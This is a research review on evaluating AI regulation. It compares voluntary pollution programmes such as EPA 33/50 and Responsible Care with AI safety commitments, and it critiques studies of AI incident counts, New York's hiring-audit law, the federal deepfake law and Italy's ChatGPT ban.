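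The timing also makes the index a poor test. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale in August 2025 into compliance.

The country and company scores also measure different things. Countries get points for having rules, while companies get many of their points for things that no European law requires, such as answering the institute's survey or having a strategy for controlling superhuman AI. Mistral can meet its legal duties and still do badly on these measures. The institute reports that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks from the most advanced models. The company is also far smaller than OpenAI or Google and has less money to spend on research that earns points.

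None of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, has published a safety framework, and the institute writes that each one's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Of the five parts, the reviewers think compliance accounts for most of what these companies do. They describe leaving the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

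This judgement makes sense if the aim is to reward companies for leadership, but less sense if the aim is to reduce harm, because a safety test protects people just as well when the law requires it. Motives still matter for predicting what a company would do if the rule were repealed, or in areas the rules do not cover.

The reviewers' explanation also leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. The three companies face the same national rules, but Z.ai scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47, so something besides regulation affects the scores. Scores differ even more among the American-owned companies, from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. To find out whether Chinese rules improved safety, researchers would need to know what the companies did before the rules applied, which the index does not cover.

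### Splitting a 50-point rise

Suppose the share of developers with a published safety framework rises from 40% to 90% in a country that passes a law, and from 40% to 75% in similar countries that do not. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is 50 − 35 = 15 points, assuming the share would have risen by 35 points without the law. This estimate could be wrong if companies elsewhere had other reasons to publish, or if the countries were less similar than they seemed.

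| Assumption | Share at home without the law | Points due to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies elsewhere show what would have happened at home | 75% | 15 |
| 10 of the 35 points elsewhere came from companies expecting a similar law | 65% | 25 |
| All 35 points elsewhere came from companies expecting a similar law | 40% | 50 |
| Companies at home were keener and would have gained 45 points anyway | 85% | 5 |
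| 10 of the first 40 points at home came from companies expecting the law | 65% | 25 |

The same data are consistent with an effect of anywhere from 5 to 50 points. If companies elsewhere changed their practices because the first country's law made similar laws more likely, then the law also caused some of the rise abroad, but the comparison subtracts that rise when estimating the law's effect.

None of these figures measures harm. A framework that only describes existing practice would count towards the 90% as much as one that stopped the release of a dangerous model.

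### Designs that help

The most useful step is to measure companies' conduct before anyone proposes or signs a rule. For SB 53, a baseline from the summer of 2025 is too late, because California's legislature had been debating a stricter bill since early 2024. Researchers can partly rebuild earlier baselines from archived copies of companies' websites, but cannot recover what companies did without publishing it.

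Researchers can also compare signatories with companies that did not sign. Seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index signed the Seoul commitments, and five of the seven have published frameworks. The two that did not sign, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have not published any. This difference may reflect nationality rather than signing, since both non-signatories are Chinese and all five companies with frameworks are American-owned. Comparing how companies have changed since before the summit would be fairer than comparing their current practices. Late signatories can also serve as a comparison for early ones until they join, though only two months separated the first two rounds of signing at the White House.

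Comparing voluntary schemes with binding laws is similarly difficult. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. The arrangements for the most capable systems tended to have the weakest institutions. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether powerful AI is harder to govern or just happens to have weaker rules.

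When a duty takes effect before its penalty, researchers can separate the effects of the two. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties in the EU since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. If companies' conduct improved mainly around the second date, the fines probably mattered. If nothing changed then, companies may have already complied or may not have feared the fines.

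New York's law can help test whether California's SB 53 improved companies' frameworks. It will impose similar duties on much the same companies a year later, so frameworks should change little when it takes effect in January 2027. If they improve sharply that month, something other than the law is probably the cause, and it may also have improved them when SB 53 took effect. A faster response to incidents could be an effect of New York's law, because its deadlines differ from SB 53's.

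Conduct above the legal minimum is useful evidence because compliance cannot explain it. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so a company that commissions one has another reason, such as pressure from customers or the hope of heading off a stricter law. Conduct clustered at the minimum suggests that the law is having an effect. If most developers reported incidents on the 14th or 15th day, the 15-day deadline probably prompted the reports. If a company used to do more than the law requires and now does only the minimum, that would suggest the law had weakened its standards.

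Repealing a rule can also help show how much it affected behavior. Goolsbee and Syverson found that visits to businesses recovered only slightly after pandemic shutdown orders ended. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and Wang and colleagues note that the companies' voluntary commitments remained in place. If developers kept up the testing that the order had encouraged, the order was probably not sustaining it by then. The order could still have led them to start, since companies may keep doing something once they have paid to set it up.

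Comparing companies across a border could work for those that use AI, even though it fails for developers, who sell the same models everywhere. An employer that screens job applicants with software may operate in only one state. Researchers could send the same kind of fictitious applications as in the audit example to employers on either side of a state line, where only one state has a law on automated hiring, and compare the results. They would have to leave out large employers that recruit in both states, because these may use the same software in both.

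Some official data will arrive too late to provide a baseline. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents that developers report. Developers had no duty to report such incidents to the state before SB 53, so there will be no earlier figures to compare with the first summary.

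## Do voluntary programmes reduce harm in other industries?

Since the 1990s, economists have studied voluntary promises to pollute less, using much better data than anyone has on AI. American factories have had to report their yearly releases of several hundred toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories must report their releases even if their owners have not joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

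### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. About 1,300 of the roughly 10,000 companies it invited agreed. They did not have to set a target, although more than four in five did, and they could leave without penalty. In return they got technical help, certificates and a mention in EPA reports. Releases reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early, and the EPA counted the programme as a success.

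Much of that credit was doubtful. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, cite a 1994 report in which Congress's auditors found that 40% of the cuts the EPA counted had happened before the programme began, and that 25% came from companies that never joined.

Members did cut more than non-members in most of the raw figures, which appear in Innes and Sam (2008), *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011), *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

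| Companies compared | Members' cut | Non-members' cut |
|---|---|---|
| All reporting companies, 1990 to 1996 | 59% | 43% |
| All companies in the EPA's invitation data, 1991 to 1995 | 42% | 30% |
| 368 publicly traded companies, 1991 to 1995 | 42% | 44% |

A gap like the 16 points in the top row is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because the companies that joined differed from the rest. In Innes and Sam's sample, the average member released nearly eight times as much of the 17 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, as the average non-member. Inspectors visited the average member's plants about 13 times in 1989 and 1990, compared with fewer than three times for the average non-member. About 42% of members had faced enforcement action, compared with 10% of non-members. Companies under that much pressure might have cut their releases without the programme.

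*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied the chemical industry and, after correcting for selection, still found a significant fall in members' releases between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam later put the fall at less than 19%, while *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of the field, gives about 28%.

Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. They first estimated how likely each company was to join a voluntary programme, based on its size, its past inspections and the strength of environmental groups in the states where it operated. They used that estimate to calculate a correction for unmeasured traits that affect both joining and polluting. They then compared members with non-members, allowing for this correction, each company's usual level of pollution and changes that affected all companies in a given year.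 They concluded that joining had cut members' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, with 70% to 85% of the effect coming in 1992.

They also found that joining reduced inspections of a member's plants by about 37% by 1995, although the EPA had said that members would get no relief from enforcement. If inspectors were going easier on members, the programme rewarded companies for joining, and that reward depended on companies being subject to inspections.

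Vidovic and Neha Khanna came to the opposite conclusion. (Madhu Khanna, who worked on the 1999 study, is a different person.) They compared plants within 197 companies that had joined, where some plants had made their own commitment to the EPA and most had not. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46% at the 126 committed plants and by 43% at the other 1,908. After correcting for which plants were likely to commit, they concluded that the committed plants would have made the same cuts anyway.

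Vidovic and Khanna's results are less conclusive than that. In one of the three main versions of their analysis, committed plants cut releases significantly more than the comparison plants. In another, commitment lowered a plant's releases by an estimated 43%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 75% cut to a 29% rise, so the programme could have had a large effect or none. The comparison plants also belonged to companies that had promised cuts, so the programme may have reduced their pollution too. However, when Vidovic and Khanna repeated the analysis on 8,583 plants, including those of companies that never joined, they again found no significant effect.

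Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also compared plants and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The effect weakened when they counted participation by company instead of by plant. When Vidovic and Khanna applied an earlier version of this method to their own data, participants seemed to pollute more, though the result was only weakly significant.

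Binding law explains some of the fall. The Montreal Protocol required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damage the ozone layer. Coglianese and Nash report that when one researcher removed those two from the data, the programme's apparent benefit in the chemical industry disappeared. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 under the Clean Air Act. Publicity also played a part. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about big polluters went straight to the EPA and pledged to improve.

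Together, the studies could support an effect in the first year or two, at companies regulators were already watching. They don't support the EPA's claim that the programme caused the whole 50% reduction.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its trade association made the programme a condition of membership for its 180 or so firms.

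According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels for companies to meet. A company could therefore meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and the industry association had never expelled one for falling short.

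King and Lenox asked whether shame and shared know-how could make a voluntary programme work, or whether companies would join for the reputation without making the effort. Lenox told a student newspaper that they had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for the size of each plant and what it made (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, The Duke Chronicle, 2002). Members of the programme improved more slowly than the rest of the industry.

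That finding came from an analysis that did not correct for selection. When King and Lenox used a method that removes each plant's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this result is not conclusive either, because few plants joined or left the programme during the study and the data on output were poor. For example, a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

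Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to improve on earlier work with data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used the fact that a firm joins Responsible Care as a whole, while pollution varies from plant to plant. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to become a member, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. The characteristics of a firm's other plants can therefore serve as an instrumental variable for a plant's membership.

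The raw figures made the programme look very effective. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per worker, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year elsewhere. After the correction, and after allowing for size, sub-industry and past pollution, members' plants had not reduced their pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised the toxicity-weighted figure by 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's improvement in a year. The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found self-regulation to be counter-productive.

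Correcting for selection can make a programme look better or worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that an ordinary regression made Responsible Care look worse than it was, because the firms that joined tended to be those that found it harder to cut pollution. Careful companies may join because membership requires little change from them, and heavy polluters may join for help or to deflect criticism. Without a correction, it is unclear whether a comparison of members and non-members overstates or understates a programme's effect.

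One weakness of the study is that it assumes cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another in the same firm, though its statistical checks did not contradict this. Another is that it uses the number of workers as a rough stand-in for output, so a member that replaced staff with machines would look dirtier per worker even if it released no more pollution.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants with a similar correction and found an improvement among members. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a leaking solvent mostly harms the neighbours.

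### What the better programmes had in common

*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that programmes worked better when their rules were more rigorous, for example when they set clear objectives, had independent monitoring and punished members who fell short. Rigorous programmes improved members' environmental performance and finances.

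This comparison of 23 programmes is the best evidence that design matters, but selection could account for part of the result. If only clean companies can get into a strict programme, its members will perform well whatever the programme does. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes that offer the most also demand the most, and so attract the fewest members. The EPA's Performance Track, which promised members fewer inspections, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible sites. Strict rules also tend to come together, so it is hard to tell from so few programmes which rule made the difference.

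Studies of individual programmes give some idea of what each feature does.

Voluntary programmes need clear, demanding goals, because companies can meet vague or easy ones without changing what they do. German industry pledged to cut its energy use by 20% by 2005. Brouhle and colleagues note that this meant a cut of 1.3% a year, when industry had been cutting its emissions by 2.3% a year since 1970. Nicole Darnall, who co-wrote an earlier review of nine studies, also blamed weak goals for disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). But a clear goal doesn't guarantee less harm. The EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, which ran from 1998 to 2002, had seven goals, six of them numerical, such as halving the metals released to air and water. Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining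 it reduced a plant's toxic air emissions.

Coglianese and Nash cite a study of an American greenhouse gas registry that let companies choose what to report. Participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Independent monitoring helps, though perhaps not by much. Under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, an outside body certifies each site, and certified sites spent about one week less out of compliance with the law than other sites did.

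King and Lenox report that the American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has twice given the government regulator its own assessment of a company, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies faced no comparable threat. Competition law also constrained their association by limiting how far rivals can agree to punish one another.

When the metal finishers' programme began, the EPA was proposing strict new limits on the industry's waste water. Brouhle and colleagues found that plants under a greater threat of regulation cut their emissions more, whether or not they had joined the programme. The threat seems to have produced the cuts that the programme was meant to achieve. The final rule, in 2003, exempted the industry, whose trade association called this "the achievement of a generation".

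Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes work best when the government checks members' claims and mandatory rules are a real prospect, but even then they found mostly small effects. Programmes do worse where regulators are weak. Mexico tried a voluntary scheme for its tanneries because it could not enforce its rules on them, and the scheme failed for the same reasons that enforcement had.

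### How AI commitments compare

| Condition | Pollution programmes | AI companies' commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives | 33/50 named 17 chemicals, a percentage and a date | The White House text is general, and companies that signed in Seoul choose their own risk thresholds |
| Independent monitoring | The law makes plants report releases, member or not | Outsiders rely mainly on what each company publishes |
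| Sanctions | None in 33/50, and none in practice in Responsible Care | None in the commitments, though California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework |
| Threat of law | Planned EPA rules on most of the 17 chemicals | The threat grew from 2024, and the EU, California and New York have since passed laws |

AI commitments resemble Responsible Care much more than 33/50. In both AI commitments and Responsible Care, companies set their own targets and mostly promise procedures, such as testing or writing a framework, rather than a particular level of harm. Researchers' scores of how well companies kept their White House promises are similar to the trade association's count of management practices, except that outsiders did the scoring. Responsible Care's members could have done well on such a count while their plants polluted more than similar ones.

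The threat of law is the condition that AI companies come closest to meeting. If they respond as the metal finishers did, the threat should have affected both the companies that signed and those that didn't, so comparing the two groups would miss its effect.

### Where the comparison is weak

Toluene can be measured in kilograms at every plant and in every year, but AI harms such as one company's bad chatbot answers and another's stolen model weights have no common unit.

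There are also far fewer cases to study in AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had data on thousands of plants, and their correction for selection relied on many of the firms facing different pressures in different places. A leading AI developer sells much the same model everywhere, so researchers cannot make the same comparison between locations. Even with compulsory data on thousands of plants, economists have not agreed on whether 33/50 worked.

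Having few companies could make AI commitments more effective, though. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than their share. The public could not tell one chemical company from another, so a careless firm could be protected by the industry's good reputation. That would be harder for the best-known AI developers. But a handful of rivals that agreed to enforce a promise on one another, especially a promise to slow down, could face competition law problems more readily than a large trade association would.

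It also matters whether keeping the promise is profitable. Khanna and Damon found that the 33/50 programme reduced members' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits. A developer that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a competitor, and nobody has measured whether it gains anything later.

Finally, polluters release chemicals all the time, so anyone with the data could check a 33/50 member's progress every year, but a promise to stop developing a model that crosses a danger threshold applies only if a model crosses it. Until then, a company that means the promise and one that doesn't will behave the same way, and a company can drop the promise, as several have, without having broken it.

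## What have studies of AI governance found so far?

Few studies estimate how an AI rule affects harm, and most research looks at whether companies comply. *AI literacy for safe deployment* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) came closest to testing whether better-governed countries have less harm from AI, comparing 62 countries from 2014 to 2024.

### Incident counts in 62 countries

Park and colleagues took each country's number of AI incidents and hazards from the OECD's monitor, and two scores from the Tortoise Global AI Index. They used the talent score, which measures the supply of skilled AI professionals, as a proxy for "AI literacy", and the operating environment score as a proxy for the institutions and regulations that support responsible use of AI.

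The analysis used a correlated random effects negative binomial model, which is a count model that allows for incidents coming in bursts. In this model, each extra point on a score changes the expected number of incidents by a fixed percentage.

Random effects give each country its own usual level of incidents. The basic version assumes that this level has nothing to do with the country's scores. That is unlikely here, because a country with a large AI industry probably has both more engineers and more incidents. The correlated version therefore adds each country's average scores over the whole period, so that the estimates depend mostly on what happens when a country's scores change. In simplified form:

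log(expected incidents) = country's usual level + a × talent + b × environment + c × talent × environment

Park and colleagues found that countries with more AI talent had more recorded incidents (a is positive), but that this association was weaker where the operating environment was stronger (c is negative). To illustrate with invented numbers, if a were 0.03 and c were −0.0004, ten more points of talent would be associated with 22% more incidents in a country with an environment score of 25, 11% more at a score of 50, and no more at 75.

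They attribute the first result to more AI use and better recording of incidents, and the second to governance reducing risk. They advise governments to match investment in skills with regulation. That may be good advice, but the study is weak evidence for it.

The Tortoise index's operating environment score is a poor measure of regulation because it also covers public opinion about AI. The index ranks countries by AI capacity, so a high score could mean that the rules suit AI developers, not that they protect anyone. It scores governments' AI strategies separately.

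Because the score includes public opinion, reverse causation could produce the result. Reported incidents probably make people trust AI less, which would lower a country's score, so countries with few incidents would tend to have high scores even if their regulations did nothing. Governments also tighten rules after incidents, which would create a bias in the opposite direction by associating strong regulation with more harm. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

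Another problem is how to measure exposure to AI. The number of AI engineers is a better measure of how much AI a country builds than of how much it uses, and people can use chatbots heavily in a country that builds none. Unless the model includes a separate measure of use, fewer incidents could just reflect less AI use.

Differences in how harm is reported could also explain the weaker link in countries with a strong environment. If victims there go to a regulator that settles complaints privately, fewer cases reach the news. The country would then look safer than one with the same amount of harm where victims go to journalists.

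The Tortoise scores also cover too few years. SecurityInformed's *Tortoise Media News* described the 2024 edition as the fifth, so at least six of the study's 11 years had no published score. Scores for those years would have to come from other data or another year's edition. If a country keeps the same score for several years, the model has no changes in that period to use, so its estimates depend more on differences between countries. Scores can also shift because the index itself changed. SecurityInformed reports that the index added new indicators in 2024 and grew from 62 countries to 83.

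Finally, the link between talent and incidents may flatten out once a country has a lot of talent. If those countries also tend to have high environment scores, the flattening could appear in the model as an effect of governance.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the OECD's counts of AI incidents to forecast monthly incidents up to 2030. They exceed 2,500 a month in the worst case, reach about 1,000 in the average case, and fall below current levels in the best case, which has strong regulatory oversight. The forecasts use exponential smoothing, which extends past counts into the future and gives recent months more weight. This method can't estimate the effect of regulation, so the benefit of oversight in the best case is an assumption.

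### Legal duties in 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of governance in cases of harm. They took records from the AI Incident Database for 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with how organisations manage AI systems after release, leaving 480 incidents.

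Software then searched the reports on each incident for keywords suggesting that the organisation had met various duties. These came from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Duty | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor a system after release | AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
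| Report serious incidents | AI Act | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents the duty would cover |
| Monitor risks continuously | NIST | Evidence in 9.4% of incidents |
| Withdraw or suspend a system | NIST | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
| Data protection duties | GDPR | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

The 77.1% that Mumtaz and colleagues count as non-compliance with the AI Act does not measure how often the law was broken. The monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems on the EU market, and it did not apply to anyone before August 2026. The sample starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, and the percentage covers all 480 incidents, including those outside the EU.

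News stories are also a poor source on monitoring. An article about a wrongful arrest will describe the faulty face match but rarely mention whether the software's developer tracks errors. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that evidence can be missing because of gaps in public reporting, and say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgement.

They found that the organisation's own monitoring detected the problem in 24 of the 480 incidents, and somebody outside the organisation detected it in the other 456. They classed 87.5% of the internally detected cases as fully or partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the externally detected ones.

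Most of that gap is probably built into the method. The software used monitoring keywords and how the problem came to light to decide whether an organisation had monitored its system, so an organisation that found its own problem had evidence of monitoring almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues don't discuss this overlap, though they warn that 24 is a small number and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in general. They still suggest that monitoring could directly improve compliance.

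The study can't show whether any of these duties prevents harm, because it contains only cases in which something went wrong. If monitoring had stopped 1,000 other failures before anyone noticed them, none would be in the database. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to sample AI systems with and without monitoring and count how many in each group caused harm.

### New York City's hiring law

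Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made New York City the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use automated software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test each year whether the software's results differ by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

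Auditors report an impact ratio. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. Lawmakers were relying on applicants to avoid employers with biased software, and on employers to respond by buying fairer software.

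*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early check on compliance with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey of employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers only software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does, so two employers could reach different answers about the same product. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call a missing report "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has software outside the law's scope or is breaking the law.

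Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But employers had good reason to keep bad results private, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination under other laws. In a related study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

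Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using software in hiring above 98%. *Auditing the Audits*, a page about the same study, adds that the ratio between groups' selection rates could often fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex are taken into account. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 are selected, and 100 women, of whom 45 are selected, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. If the audit leaves out another 100 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women and only 10 of them selected, the true ratio is 0.55.

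In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department. Since the department relied on complaints to find violations, few employers faced much risk of enforcement. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

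Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on how its agencies should govern AI.

The hiring law changed some employers' behaviour in a way lawmakers had not planned. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the software altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer in the 2023 survey said that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the software reduces exposure to biased software, but it helps applicants only if the people who replace the software are fairer. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

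Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The published audits come from employers that chose to publish, and there are no comparable audits from before the law. Stronger enforcement may offer a better test. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. If employers publish many more audits soon after the first fines, and those audits show lower impact ratios than earlier ones, that would suggest that weak enforcement had let employers hide bad results, and it would make hiring software look worse just as the law began to work.

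Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, employers there break the law if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Researchers could compare the two approaches by submitting fictitious applications, but they would need results from before January 2026 to measure the Illinois rule's effect.

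### The federal law on sexual deepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured something much closer to harm. They studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after the president had said he would sign it. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider. The timing suggests that the Act contributed to the shutdown, but nobody has confirmed this.

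Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other sites: the message board 4chan and two pornographic sites that they call A and B. They used synthetic control, but built the comparison from other sections of the same site instead of other countries. For example, they combined sections of site A that don't host deepfakes into a mix that tracked its deepfake section before the House vote. To see how unusual the gap between the two was after the vote, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections.

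| Section | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
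| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Posts increased where a successful law would have reduced them. Posts in the "Celebrities" section fell, but the fall was not statistically significant, and users may just have stopped using the label. On 4chan, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

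They conclude that the law and the shutdown moved activity between sites without reducing it. The study is good evidence that activity on these sites did not fall sharply, but weaker evidence that the law and the shutdown caused the rise. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would have increased posts in the AI sections, but not in a section for vintage photographs, even without the law.

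Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably explain only a small part of the rise. An earlier study counted about 49,000 posts there, an average of roughly 130 a week over the site's seven years. Site A alone gained 737 a week.

The timing also makes the cause uncertain. Posts on site A began to diverge from the comparison in mid-March, before the House vote but around the time of a compliance deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. Users may have anticipated the American law, or something else may have caused the change. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date to 16 March, the gap was similar, at 763 posts a week. They acknowledge they can't separate the effects of the two laws and the shutdown. 4chan was also offline for 11 days until just before the vote, so its result depends partly on how quickly different boards recovered.

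The study tested only the Act's criminal ban, which took effect when the president signed the Act in May 2025. Platforms had a year to set up a system for removing images when victims ask, and the data end before that deadline. The removal requirement could have a larger effect than the ban, though probably not on site A, which appears to ignore removal requests and has infrastructure linked to Belize.

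### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. The ban was sudden and applied to one country, which makes it easier to study than most AI rules.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used difference-in-differences to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, the code-sharing site. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing a new software version fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy, from an average of 2.4%, on the first two working days after the country banned ChatGPT. The paper's headline figure of a 50% fall in output comes from this estimate. The effect disappeared in the following days.

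The headline figure overstates the disruption. Releases were one of four measures of output, and the other three did not change significantly. There was also no significant change among programmers who listed no organisation.

Italians also found ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky report a rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that programmers' productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban, and notes that this understates the effect on those who lost access. If a fifth of the programmers got around the ban and lost no productivity, the fall among the rest would be about 11%.

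The same problem affects any study of a rule that people can evade. The average measures the ban's effect in practice, while the larger figure estimates the effect a ban might have if nobody could evade it. Both studies measured programmers' work, although the ban was meant to protect people's personal data.
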